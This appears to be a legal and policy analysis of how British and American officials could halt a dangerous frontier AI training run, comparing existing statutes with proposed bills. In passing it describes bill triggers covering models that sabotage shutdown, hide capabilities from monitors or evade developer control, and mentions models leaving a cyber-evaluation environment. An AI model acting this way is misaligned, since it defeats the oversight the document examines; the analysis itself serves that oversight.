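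Judges also defer to ministers about threats to national security. In December 2022 the government used the investment Act to order L1T FM Holdings, a company with links to sanctioned Russian businessmen, to sell a British broadband firm. L1T challenged the order, and the High Court upheld it in 2024. A developer would probably lose too if its only argument was that it disagreed with AISI about how dangerous its model was.

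A halted developer would have a better chance in court if the government had treated it unfairly. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the ban in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The Treasury had not let the bank respond beforehand, and it could not justify singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk. The developer could make both arguments if it had never seen AISI's evidence and its competitors were training comparable models. AISI could prepare for this by sharing a draft of its findings with the developer and testing rival models where it had access.

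Ministers would also find it harder than American officials to hide a reassuring AISI report. In a judicial review, the government has a duty of candour, so it must explain its decision fully and disclose facts that hurt its case. But it can ask the court to hear sensitive evidence in private, where security-cleared lawyers represent the developer's interests, and the developer's own experts might never see that evidence.

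Some peers wanted to give AISI powers of its own. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, would have let AISI set safety standards, inspect advanced systems and require companies to suspend their "provision or deployment". Those words cover a model's release or use, so the amendment would not clearly have let AISI stop a training run.

### Training outside Britain

British law matters less because, as Smith points out, the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and can train on machines abroad. A British order could stop its London staff from working on a model, but the company could hand the work to colleagues in California.

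The Civil Contingencies Act covers emergencies that arise outside the United Kingdom, so a dangerous training run in Texas could justify emergency regulations. Ministers could then stop British companies from using the model or helping to build it, but they could not make an American data centre switch off its machines. Directions under the bill could require a regulated company to act abroad, but a British court could do little to enforce them against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

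The government has used the same reasoning against wider powers. It rejected proposals for an AI "kill switch" in September 2026, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if developers could build them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good argument about American models, but it does not apply to a training run in Britain, where a halt would at least delay the developer while it looked for computers in another country. Moving the weights abroad might also require an export licence, which ministers could refuse if the model was likely to reach people who would misuse it.

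To halt a training run in the United States, AISI would have to persuade American officials to act. It might not learn of the danger in time, because its access to American models depends on the developers' cooperation and, as has been evident since September 2026, on the White House's.

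## Laws that already tie an adviser's finding to another body's order

No statute specifies what a president or minister must do after receiving a risk finding from CAISI or AISI. Congress has written such rules for advice from intelligence analysts on foreign takeovers, accident investigators on air safety, and biologists on endangered species. In each case someone else decides, but the three laws differ widely in how freely that person can ignore the advice.

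### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It works under the part of the DPA that does not expire. The treasury secretary chairs it and eight other senior officials vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The director of national intelligence sits on the committee without a vote.

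The director analyzes the threat from the foreign buyer. The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* requires this analysis within 30 days after the committee accepts notice of a deal, and gives the director no policy role on the committee beyond providing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* explains that the committee also weighs how vulnerable the American business is and what the consequences of an attack or theft would be. The committee must complete this wider assessment before it suspends a deal or refers one to the president.

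An AI institute could fit into a similar arrangement. A committee could combine CAISI's account of what a model can do with the intelligence agencies' evidence about foreign spies.

A difficult CFIUS case, however, can take 105 days or longer, by which time the developer in the test case would have finished training. The first review lasts up to 45 days and a full investigation up to 45 more, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide.

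The president can suspend or prohibit a deal if "credible evidence" leads him to believe that the foreign buyer might threaten national security. He must also judge that no other law, apart from IEEPA, deals with the problem adequately. The statute lists factors for him to consider, but he doesn't have to agree with the intelligence director or the committee.

#### The wind farms in Oregon

In 2012 Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and near US Navy training airspace. CFIUS reviewed the purchase and ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay away from the sites. That September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Neither he nor CFIUS had shown Ralls the evidence.

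Ralls sued, and the government pointed out that the statute shields the president's orders from judicial review. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted that it could not review Obama's decision but held that it could review how he reached it. The Constitution entitled Ralls to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) explains. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014), no appeals court had previously required the government to disclose evidence from a CFIUS review.

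The ruling came almost 22 months after Obama's order and did not return the wind farms to Ralls, which settled in 2015. Under that ruling, the developer in the test case would probably be entitled to see an unclassified risk finding even if Congress barred courts from reviewing the halt. Disclosure would be a light burden if the institute had written the finding for outside readers.

The Ralls case is also relevant to halting a training run because CFIUS stopped work in progress on American soil, about a month after Ralls notified it of the purchase. However, the committee needs a foreign investment to review, and its orders must address a risk that the investment creates. Ralls had bought all of each project. In the test case, the committee could make a foreign shareholder sell its stake or could cut off its access to technical information, and the developer could continue training.

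### Air safety

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them, but it cannot order an airline to do anything. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, makes the rules for aircraft. Congress separated the board from that department in the 1970s so that it could investigate the government's own mistakes. The board has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, including 131 in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

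The board's leverage comes mainly from the transportation secretary's duty to reply to its recommendations. Under *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code, the secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give detailed reasons for any refusal and a timetable for any promised action. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply, and the secretary must report to Congress every year on unfinished and rejected recommendations about airlines.

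Recipients accept most of the board's recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008. In a more recent fact sheet, quoted by the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel, the FAA said that it and the board agree on what to do "about 80 percent of the time". These rates are impressive for a body with no power to give orders, but a small change to a maintenance manual counts the same as new equipment for thousands of aircraft.

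#### Seventeen years of refusals

One of the NTSB's unsuccessful recommendations concerned ADS-B. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, and aircraft with ADS-B In receive those broadcasts and can warn the pilot of nearby traffic. In 2008, the FAA was writing a rule that would require only ADS-B Out, and the NTSB urged it to require both, but the FAA did not. In 2021, after a collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska killed six people, the NTSB asked for both on commuter and on-demand flights. The FAA agreed that the equipment improved safety but preferred voluntary adoption, according to the trade publication The Air Current.

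On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that ADS-B In would have alerted the helicopter's crew, who received no alert, 48 seconds before the collision. It would have given the jet's pilots 59 seconds of warning instead of about 19 (Homendy (2026), *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*).

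Homendy was defending her own agency's advice, and the missing equipment was not the only cause. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also attributes the collision to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, oversight and risk management. Even so, 40 extra seconds would give a pilot much more time to turn.

The board and the FAA continued to disagree after the collision. The board issued 50 new recommendations in January 2026. In September it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In, as Ryan (2026) reported for the aviation site AVweb. The duty to reply had made the disagreement public, and Congress was considering bills on the subject. But unless Congress intervenes, an agency can keep refusing a recommendation as long as it explains why.

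### Endangered species

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gives an adviser far more influence. Before a federal agency approves, funds or carries out a project that may harm a protected species, it must consult one of two wildlife agencies. If harm is likely, the wildlife agency writes a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival. If the wildlife agency concludes that it would, it must also identify any reasonable alternatives. During the consultation, the agency in charge of the project may not make irreversible commitments that would rule out such alternatives.

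The opinion is formally only advice. The Supreme Court considered its effect in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a case about the Klamath Project, a system of federal dams and canals in Oregon and California. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that the project was likely to jeopardize two species of fish and proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project, said it would comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts expected to lose water, so they sued the Service, rather than the Bureau, over the opinion.

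The government argued that they had picked the wrong target because the Bureau was free to reject the advice. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed for two reasons:

- **Practical force.** Agencies very rarely defied these opinions, and one that did would have to justify itself on questions of biology outside its expertise. Scalia wrote that the opinion had a "powerful coercive effect", so the ranchers could fairly blame the Service for their loss.
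- **Legal effect.** The opinion came with a statement that worked as a permit. If the Bureau followed its conditions, it could lawfully harm some of the fish. If it ignored them, its employees risked fines and prison. The opinion therefore had legal consequences, which made it final agency action that a court could review.

Scalia contrasted the opinion with the reports on the census in *Franklin* and on closing military bases in *Dalton*. Those reports did not change anyone's legal position, and the president could accept or reject them, so nobody could sue over them.

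The Act also requires agencies to use the best scientific data available. The Court thought Congress included this requirement partly to prevent needless economic damage from mistaken findings, which gave the ranchers grounds to challenge the Service's science. An AI developer could use a similar clause to challenge an institute's tests.

#### A committee that can override the biologists

In 1978, Congress created a committee that can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act despite the biologists' findings. The committee has six senior officials and a member from each affected state. People call it the "God Squad" because it can allow a species to die out. Ordinarily, it must find that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action. It granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years, according to the Congressional Research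 Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

The Act also requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. Nobody had used this provision before 2026. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth made that finding for oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico. A year earlier, the National Marine Fisheries Service had concluded that without precautions this work could jeopardize Rice's whale, of which an estimated 51 remain.

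The committee met and voted to approve the exemption within 15 minutes, according to the Notice & Comment essay *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026). No oil company had applied for it. Hegseth feared that environmental lawsuits might interrupt oil production, but he did not argue that the precautions themselves were hurting the armed forces.

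The exemption also led a federal judge in Maryland to dismiss a challenge to the biologists' Gulf opinion as moot, as Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*. Environmental groups also challenged the exemption itself. The Justice Department argued that one of them had filed in the wrong court, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). In November, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported another dismissal.

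A similar shortcut in an AI law might get more use. Officials who worry about falling behind China already treat advanced AI as a military asset. If CAISI's finding triggered a halt unless the defense secretary objected, the secretary could object that the country needed the model, and training would continue.

### Three strengths of link

An adviser's finding can be tied to someone else's decision in three ways, from weakest to strongest:

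1. The decision-maker may consider the finding. The president has this freedom in foreign-investment cases, although the law guarantees that the committee receives an intelligence analysis.
2. The decision-maker must answer the finding publicly, by a deadline and with reasons for any refusal. The transportation secretary has this duty.
3. The decision-maker must act on the finding unless someone formally overrides it. The Endangered Species Act comes close to this, since an agency that wants to go ahead against a biological opinion takes a serious legal risk unless it gets an exemption.

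If a law allows but does not require a president to consider a finding, he can do nothing, or he can act on it the same day if another law lets him order the halt. Requiring him to respond to the finding would not delay an order, but a 90-day deadline would be useless for a training run with two months left. Congress could require a response within 48 hours, which seems feasible for a decision about one company.

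A duty to act should produce the quickest halt once the institute has reported, because a halt would be the default. The delay would come before the report, since an institute that knew its finding would stop a very expensive project would want to repeat its tests and have lawyers check every sentence. Months of study are workable under the Endangered Species Act because many projects have to wait for federal approval. A training run needs no approval and would continue during the study, so Congress would also have to require a pause while the institute worked.

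The more tightly a law ties an adviser's finding to an order, the more the adviser needs protection from the officials it advises. The intelligence director works for the president, but this causes few problems in investment cases because the president can disregard the analysis anyway. The NTSB can call the FAA's replies unacceptable because it is outside the FAA's department. CAISI could hardly grade the commerce secretary's replies while it takes directions from him. If a finding required the government to act, officials who wanted a particular outcome would have even more reason to pressure the institute or replace its director.

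Developers would also have more reason to withhold information. Companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Congress could give developers the same protection, but that would not reassure a company that mainly feared a halt.

In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the father of a pilot who had died in a crash asked the D.C. Circuit to review the board's conclusion that she was at fault. The court refused because the board's reports have no legal consequences. A court would probably also refuse to review an AI risk finding that officials only had to consider or answer, but a developer could still challenge a halt order.

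If the finding itself triggered a halt, *Bennett* would probably let the developer sue the institute as soon as the finding came out, before any secretary had signed an order. The developer could ask a judge to suspend the finding to prevent the halt. But the lawsuit would also give the public an early test of the evidence. People who wanted the halt might also be able to sue if the secretary failed to act. For that to work well, Congress would have to give the duty to act to a secretary, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president.

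For the test case, requiring a public answer within 48 hours looks like the best trade-off of the three. It would add almost no delay, create few new grounds for a lawsuit, and make it harder for a president to suppress a warning. But it would not force a reluctant president to act or give a willing one any new power to stop training.

Reports from CAISI and AISI currently have the weakest link to another body's order, in that officials may consider them but don't have to. CAISI's position is also weaker than the intelligence director's, because Congress requires the director to analyze every foreign deal that comes before CFIUS, while no statute requires anyone to ask CAISI about a dangerous model. Some bills in Congress would change this. Under *Bennett*, a CAISI finding now resembles the census report in *Franklin*, so a developer could not sue over it.

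AISI is in much the same position, because no Act sets a deadline for ministers to reply to it or requires them to publish a reply. Burnham could lawfully have ignored the directors' letter in November.

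## American bills that would create a power to halt AI

Congress could avoid many of the difficulties with older statutes by writing a new one for AI. Two House bills from July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary give an AI company emergency orders, with court review afterwards. A draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would instead make the Commerce Department convince a judge first. Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act, one of the House bills, expressly covers work on a model before its release. None is law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

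### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to news of the Hugging Face break-in earlier that week. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had apparently drafted it before the news came out.

The bill applies to companies that offer a large AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order a company to use those means after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill gives CAISI no role,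 though Commerce could share CAISI's findings.

Before giving an order, the secretary must determine that at least one of these incidents has occurred:

- A model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hid a capability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
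- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a cyber evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. The secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment.

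A press release from Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself grants a narrower power, which applies only after something has gone wrong. In the test case, the institute has found a dangerous capability by testing a checkpoint, but nothing has gone wrong yet, so the secretary could not give an order on Monday.

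Even after an incident, the bill lists only measures for models that are already running. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary might argue that halting a successor's training is a proportionate response to an incident involving a released model. A court would probably want clearer wording, since the bill does not mention training.

An order would have no time limit. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and nothing in the bill prevents that court from suspending the order. A company that disobeyed an order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a hearing.

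### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

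Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Those words cover every activity a halt order might target. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold President Biden used for the reporting duty he imposed.

The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

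- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be months away. That would make the test easier to meet than the British requirement that an emergency be occurring or about to occur.

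#### Who would supply the finding

The June draft would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and required it to certify the outside evaluators who check developers' safety practices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing evaluators. Section 8 does not mention CAISI. The commerce secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding but does not need the under secretary's agreement.

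Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an evaluator, which would have regular access to the company. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would then have to consider issuing an order but would not have to issue one, which makes this the weakest step between a finding and a decision.

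In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The bill's size limits apply to the evaluator requirement but not to emergency orders, which the secretary could give to any developer of a frontier model. However, a company that had raised a lot of money but had no revenue would have no evaluator inside it, so the secretary might not learn about a danger there. The lack of revenue would also exclude the company from the Kill Switch Act entirely.

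#### Provisional and final orders

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The order would require only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, with no technical assessment. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time.

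A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing before an officer chosen by the secretary. The secretary must show the developer the evidence, carry the burden of justifying the order and decide within 30 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

Courts could not suspend a provisional order unless the developer claimed that the halt power itself or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. Ordinary review would begin only after a final order, in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or contrary to law, a standard that leaves the secretary considerable room for judgment.

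This timetable leaves a serious gap in judicial review. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a developer could lose 45 days of training, and no court could review whether the order had been justified. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

A violator could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

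### Anthropic's proposal and its leaked draft

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, Anthropic itself proposed a framework that would let the government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Developers of the most powerful models would also have to undergo independent safety tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules "carefully designed to prevent government overreach". The proposal concerned deployment, but one of its four risk categories was AI that speeds up AI development, which can happen inside a company before any release.

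The company later drafted legislation based on these ideas for a few congressional offices, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

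These thresholds closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

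Under the draft, evaluators would register with Commerce, and the companies they assessed could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft sets no licensing standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome checks. That seems likely, because a developer choosing between two registered firms has little reason to pay more for the stricter one.

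After several days of criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's treatment of state laws and said it was open to discussing the blocking power. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but credits it with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

### How the proposals compare

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
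|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Discussion draft, under revision |
| **Who makes the finding** | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, on Commerce's petition |
| **Role of CAISI or evaluators** | None, beyond consultation with Commerce | Licensed evaluators refer imminent risks within 72 hours | Registered evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
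| **Legal threshold** | A listed incident has already occurred | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk on a similar scale |
| **Who issues the order** | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal judge |
| **Activities covered** | Running a model and giving users access | Development, deployment and internal use | Release or use |
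| **Duration** | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | As long as the court's order lasts |
| **When a court is involved** | After the order | After a final order | Before any order |
| **Penalties for disobeying** | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison | Contempt of court, as with other court orders |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing at that stage could delay a release, but it would come too late to stop the training.

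Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report. Anthropic opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and it wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks.

### The test case under the FRONTIER Act

If CAISI reported its finding on Monday, the commerce secretary could consult the under secretary on Tuesday and give the developer a day to respond. The secretary could then issue a provisional order on Wednesday, which would be legally binding immediately, and set Thursday as the deadline for stopping the machines.

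The order would apply regardless of the staff's nationality or any foreign interest in the chips. It would also bind any other firm that knew about the order and helped the developer break it, including the company that rents computing power to the developer. The developer could not avoid the order by restarting from its last checkpoint and calling the result a new model, because an order automatically extends to models made by modifying the original weights.

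The developer would probably argue that its half-trained model is not yet a frontier model. The bill's definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and to one that people use or can obtain in commerce. Today's largest runs probably pass that threshold well before the halfway point. If this run had not, the government could point out that the bill defines a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training of" such a model, and that a power over "development" would make little sense if it began only after development ended. These are good answers, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "or is being trained".

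The developer would also say that no catastrophe was impending, because it had no plans to release the model. CAISI would have to explain in its finding how harm could occur anyway, as AISI would under the British emergency law. If the developer asked for a hearing on Thursday, the secretary could take 30 days to decide and then issue a final order. A court could not consider the argument or the evidence until then, and the run would already have been idle for about a month.

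Among the American laws and bills considered so far, this bill resolves the test case most clearly. The government could lawfully stop the run by Friday, and CAISI would have about a month to turn an urgent warning into a finding that could withstand a court challenge.

### The test case under Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce's lawyers would spend Tuesday turning CAISI's report into a petition and might file it on Wednesday. Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an extreme case without hearing from the other side, so going to court would not necessarily rule out a fast halt.

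Commerce would have more trouble showing that the draft covered the training run. The draft would let it block a model's release or use. The developer plans no release, so Commerce would have to argue that the company was using the model by running it during reinforcement learning, or by having a checkpoint write software. Even if that argument succeeded, it might lead only to an order against internal use, and the company could keep adjusting the weights.

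Commerce would then have to prove an imminent risk to a judge who did not have to defer to its experts. The developer's researchers would know far more about the model than anyone at CAISI. They could offer many explanations for why the checkpoint behaved oddly in one test, and a cautious judge might want several days to read the reports, during which training would continue.

CAISI's finding would carry more weight here than under the FRONTIER Act, because the government could not get an order without convincing evidence. CAISI's staff would probably have to testify and face questions from the developer's lawyers. A finding written in two days for a minister would probably not hold up well. Commerce would probably not get an order by Friday to stop the run.

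### Should a judge decide before or after?

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the blocking power substantial and said the law should protect companies from its misuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

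Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the government should be able to take a model offline immediately and argue about it afterwards. In his view, ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison because a mistake with an advanced model could be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that the government can already act first in practice, and that when it did so with Fable 5, it damaged trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

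American safety law contains both approaches. The Labor Department generally has to ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger in a factory, and an order the judge issues without notice to the employer can last up to five days. Congress evidently thought mines were too dangerous to wait for a judge, so a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in one must order the miners out immediately, and the operator can seek review afterwards.

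The choice depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. If the secretary wrongly halts a training run, the developer loses time and pays for idle machines, but it keeps its latest checkpoint and can resume. If a court wrongly lets a run continue, the model might escape or someone might steal it, and no later ruling could reverse that. This is a strong argument for acting first on training, but a weaker one for a released model, because hospitals or software companies may depend on it and a sudden shutdown would hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

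Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from not blocking it. Many judges would probably consider both anyway, because they normally weigh the public interest on both sides before granting an injunction. But a developer could argue that Congress listed some harms and deliberately left out others.

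The government could act first without delaying court review for a month. District judges ruled on the TikTok ban and the steel seizure in less time. Congress could let the secretary stop a run immediately but make the order lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. To get the extension, the government would only have to show a serious question, and it could prove its full case later. In the test case, the run would stop by Friday and the developer would be in court the following week. That seems better than either proposal, although even seven days is a long time if officials are acting in bad faith.

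### What other officials could still do

The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the exclusive way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer use the Defense Production Act or IEEPA for that purpose. Doing so would go against the express will of Congress, the category in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. The bill would therefore replace the part of the proposed design that relies on general emergency law.

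The exclusivity clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who said a danger was serious but not catastrophic could still use export controls, without the bill's hearings or deadlines. In June, for example, Commerce could have said it was worried about Fable 5 reaching foreign intelligence services rather than about a billion-dollar attack. The president would then face stricter rules for the gravest dangers than for lesser ones. A better clause would cover any order to stop training or using a model on safety grounds.

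Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the revised text would need to settle which is right. If Stanciuc is right, the draft would have barred Commerce from sending the Fable 5 letter on safety grounds without going to court.

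#### California

Both proposals would also limit what states can do. California has done the most to regulate advanced AI. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not let a state official halt training. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run.

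The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. A California law that let a state official or judge halt a training run does not clearly fall within any of these areas. The developer could still argue that the law conflicted with the federal system, especially if the commerce secretary had looked at the same model and decided not to act. Anthropic's draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Cimino has since said that states should keep a role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

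*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had made a related criticism of the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Overriding them matters for a halt because a state could act when a president did not want to.

### Emergency powers before an emergency

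Civil libertarians object that governments should use emergency powers only once an emergency exists. People can see a flood or an invasion for themselves, but a halt to training would rest on a forecast by specialists. If no disaster followed the halt, officials could claim success whether or not the forecast had been right. They might keep renewing the order, as presidents have done for decades with emergencies under IEEPA.

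The Kill Switch Act avoids much of this objection because its power applies only after an incident, but for the same reason it could not stop the run in the test case. Other laws let officials act on forecasts. Mine inspectors can act before a roof falls, and health officials can quarantine a person who has been exposed to a disease but has no symptoms. Those officials have long experience of how often the danger turns into harm, while nobody has comparable records for half-trained AI models.

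The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt than a short one. After the machines stop, other specialists can test a saved checkpoint in isolation to see whether CAISI was right. The secretary could allow this work while forbidding further training. The FRONTIER Act's unlimited renewals are harder to defend, and Congress could require its own approval for any halt lasting more than, say, six months.

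### Punishing critics and protecting friends

The government could also use a halt power as a political weapon. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, since a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its public criticism. Hashim sees the leaked draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. That may explain the draft's demanding court procedure, but the fear is still reasonable.

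The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring the commerce secretary to give reasons, send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions if necessary. But provisional orders need not be public, and the under secretary who advises on them owes the job to the commerce secretary. A developer that suspected retaliation would have trouble getting to court quickly. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the halt power or the secretary's authority, but does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech. A judge might agree to hear such a claim anyway, because the Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims. Congress could add retaliation claims to the exception.

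A secretary could also show favouritism by doing nothing, since the bill would not require them to halt a dangerous run by a company with friends in the White House. The bill would make a warning harder to suppress, though, because state attorneys general could sign up to receive evaluators' urgent reports, including their view on whether a catastrophe was imminent. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would not help against inaction, since no judge could act until Commerce chose to file a petition.

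### Vague triggers

The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files to finish a task faster is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for such a case, so the secretary could in theory order a shutdown over it. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out the most absurd uses, but the company would have to comply while it contested the order. Congress could fix this by limiting the definition to conduct that risks serious harm.

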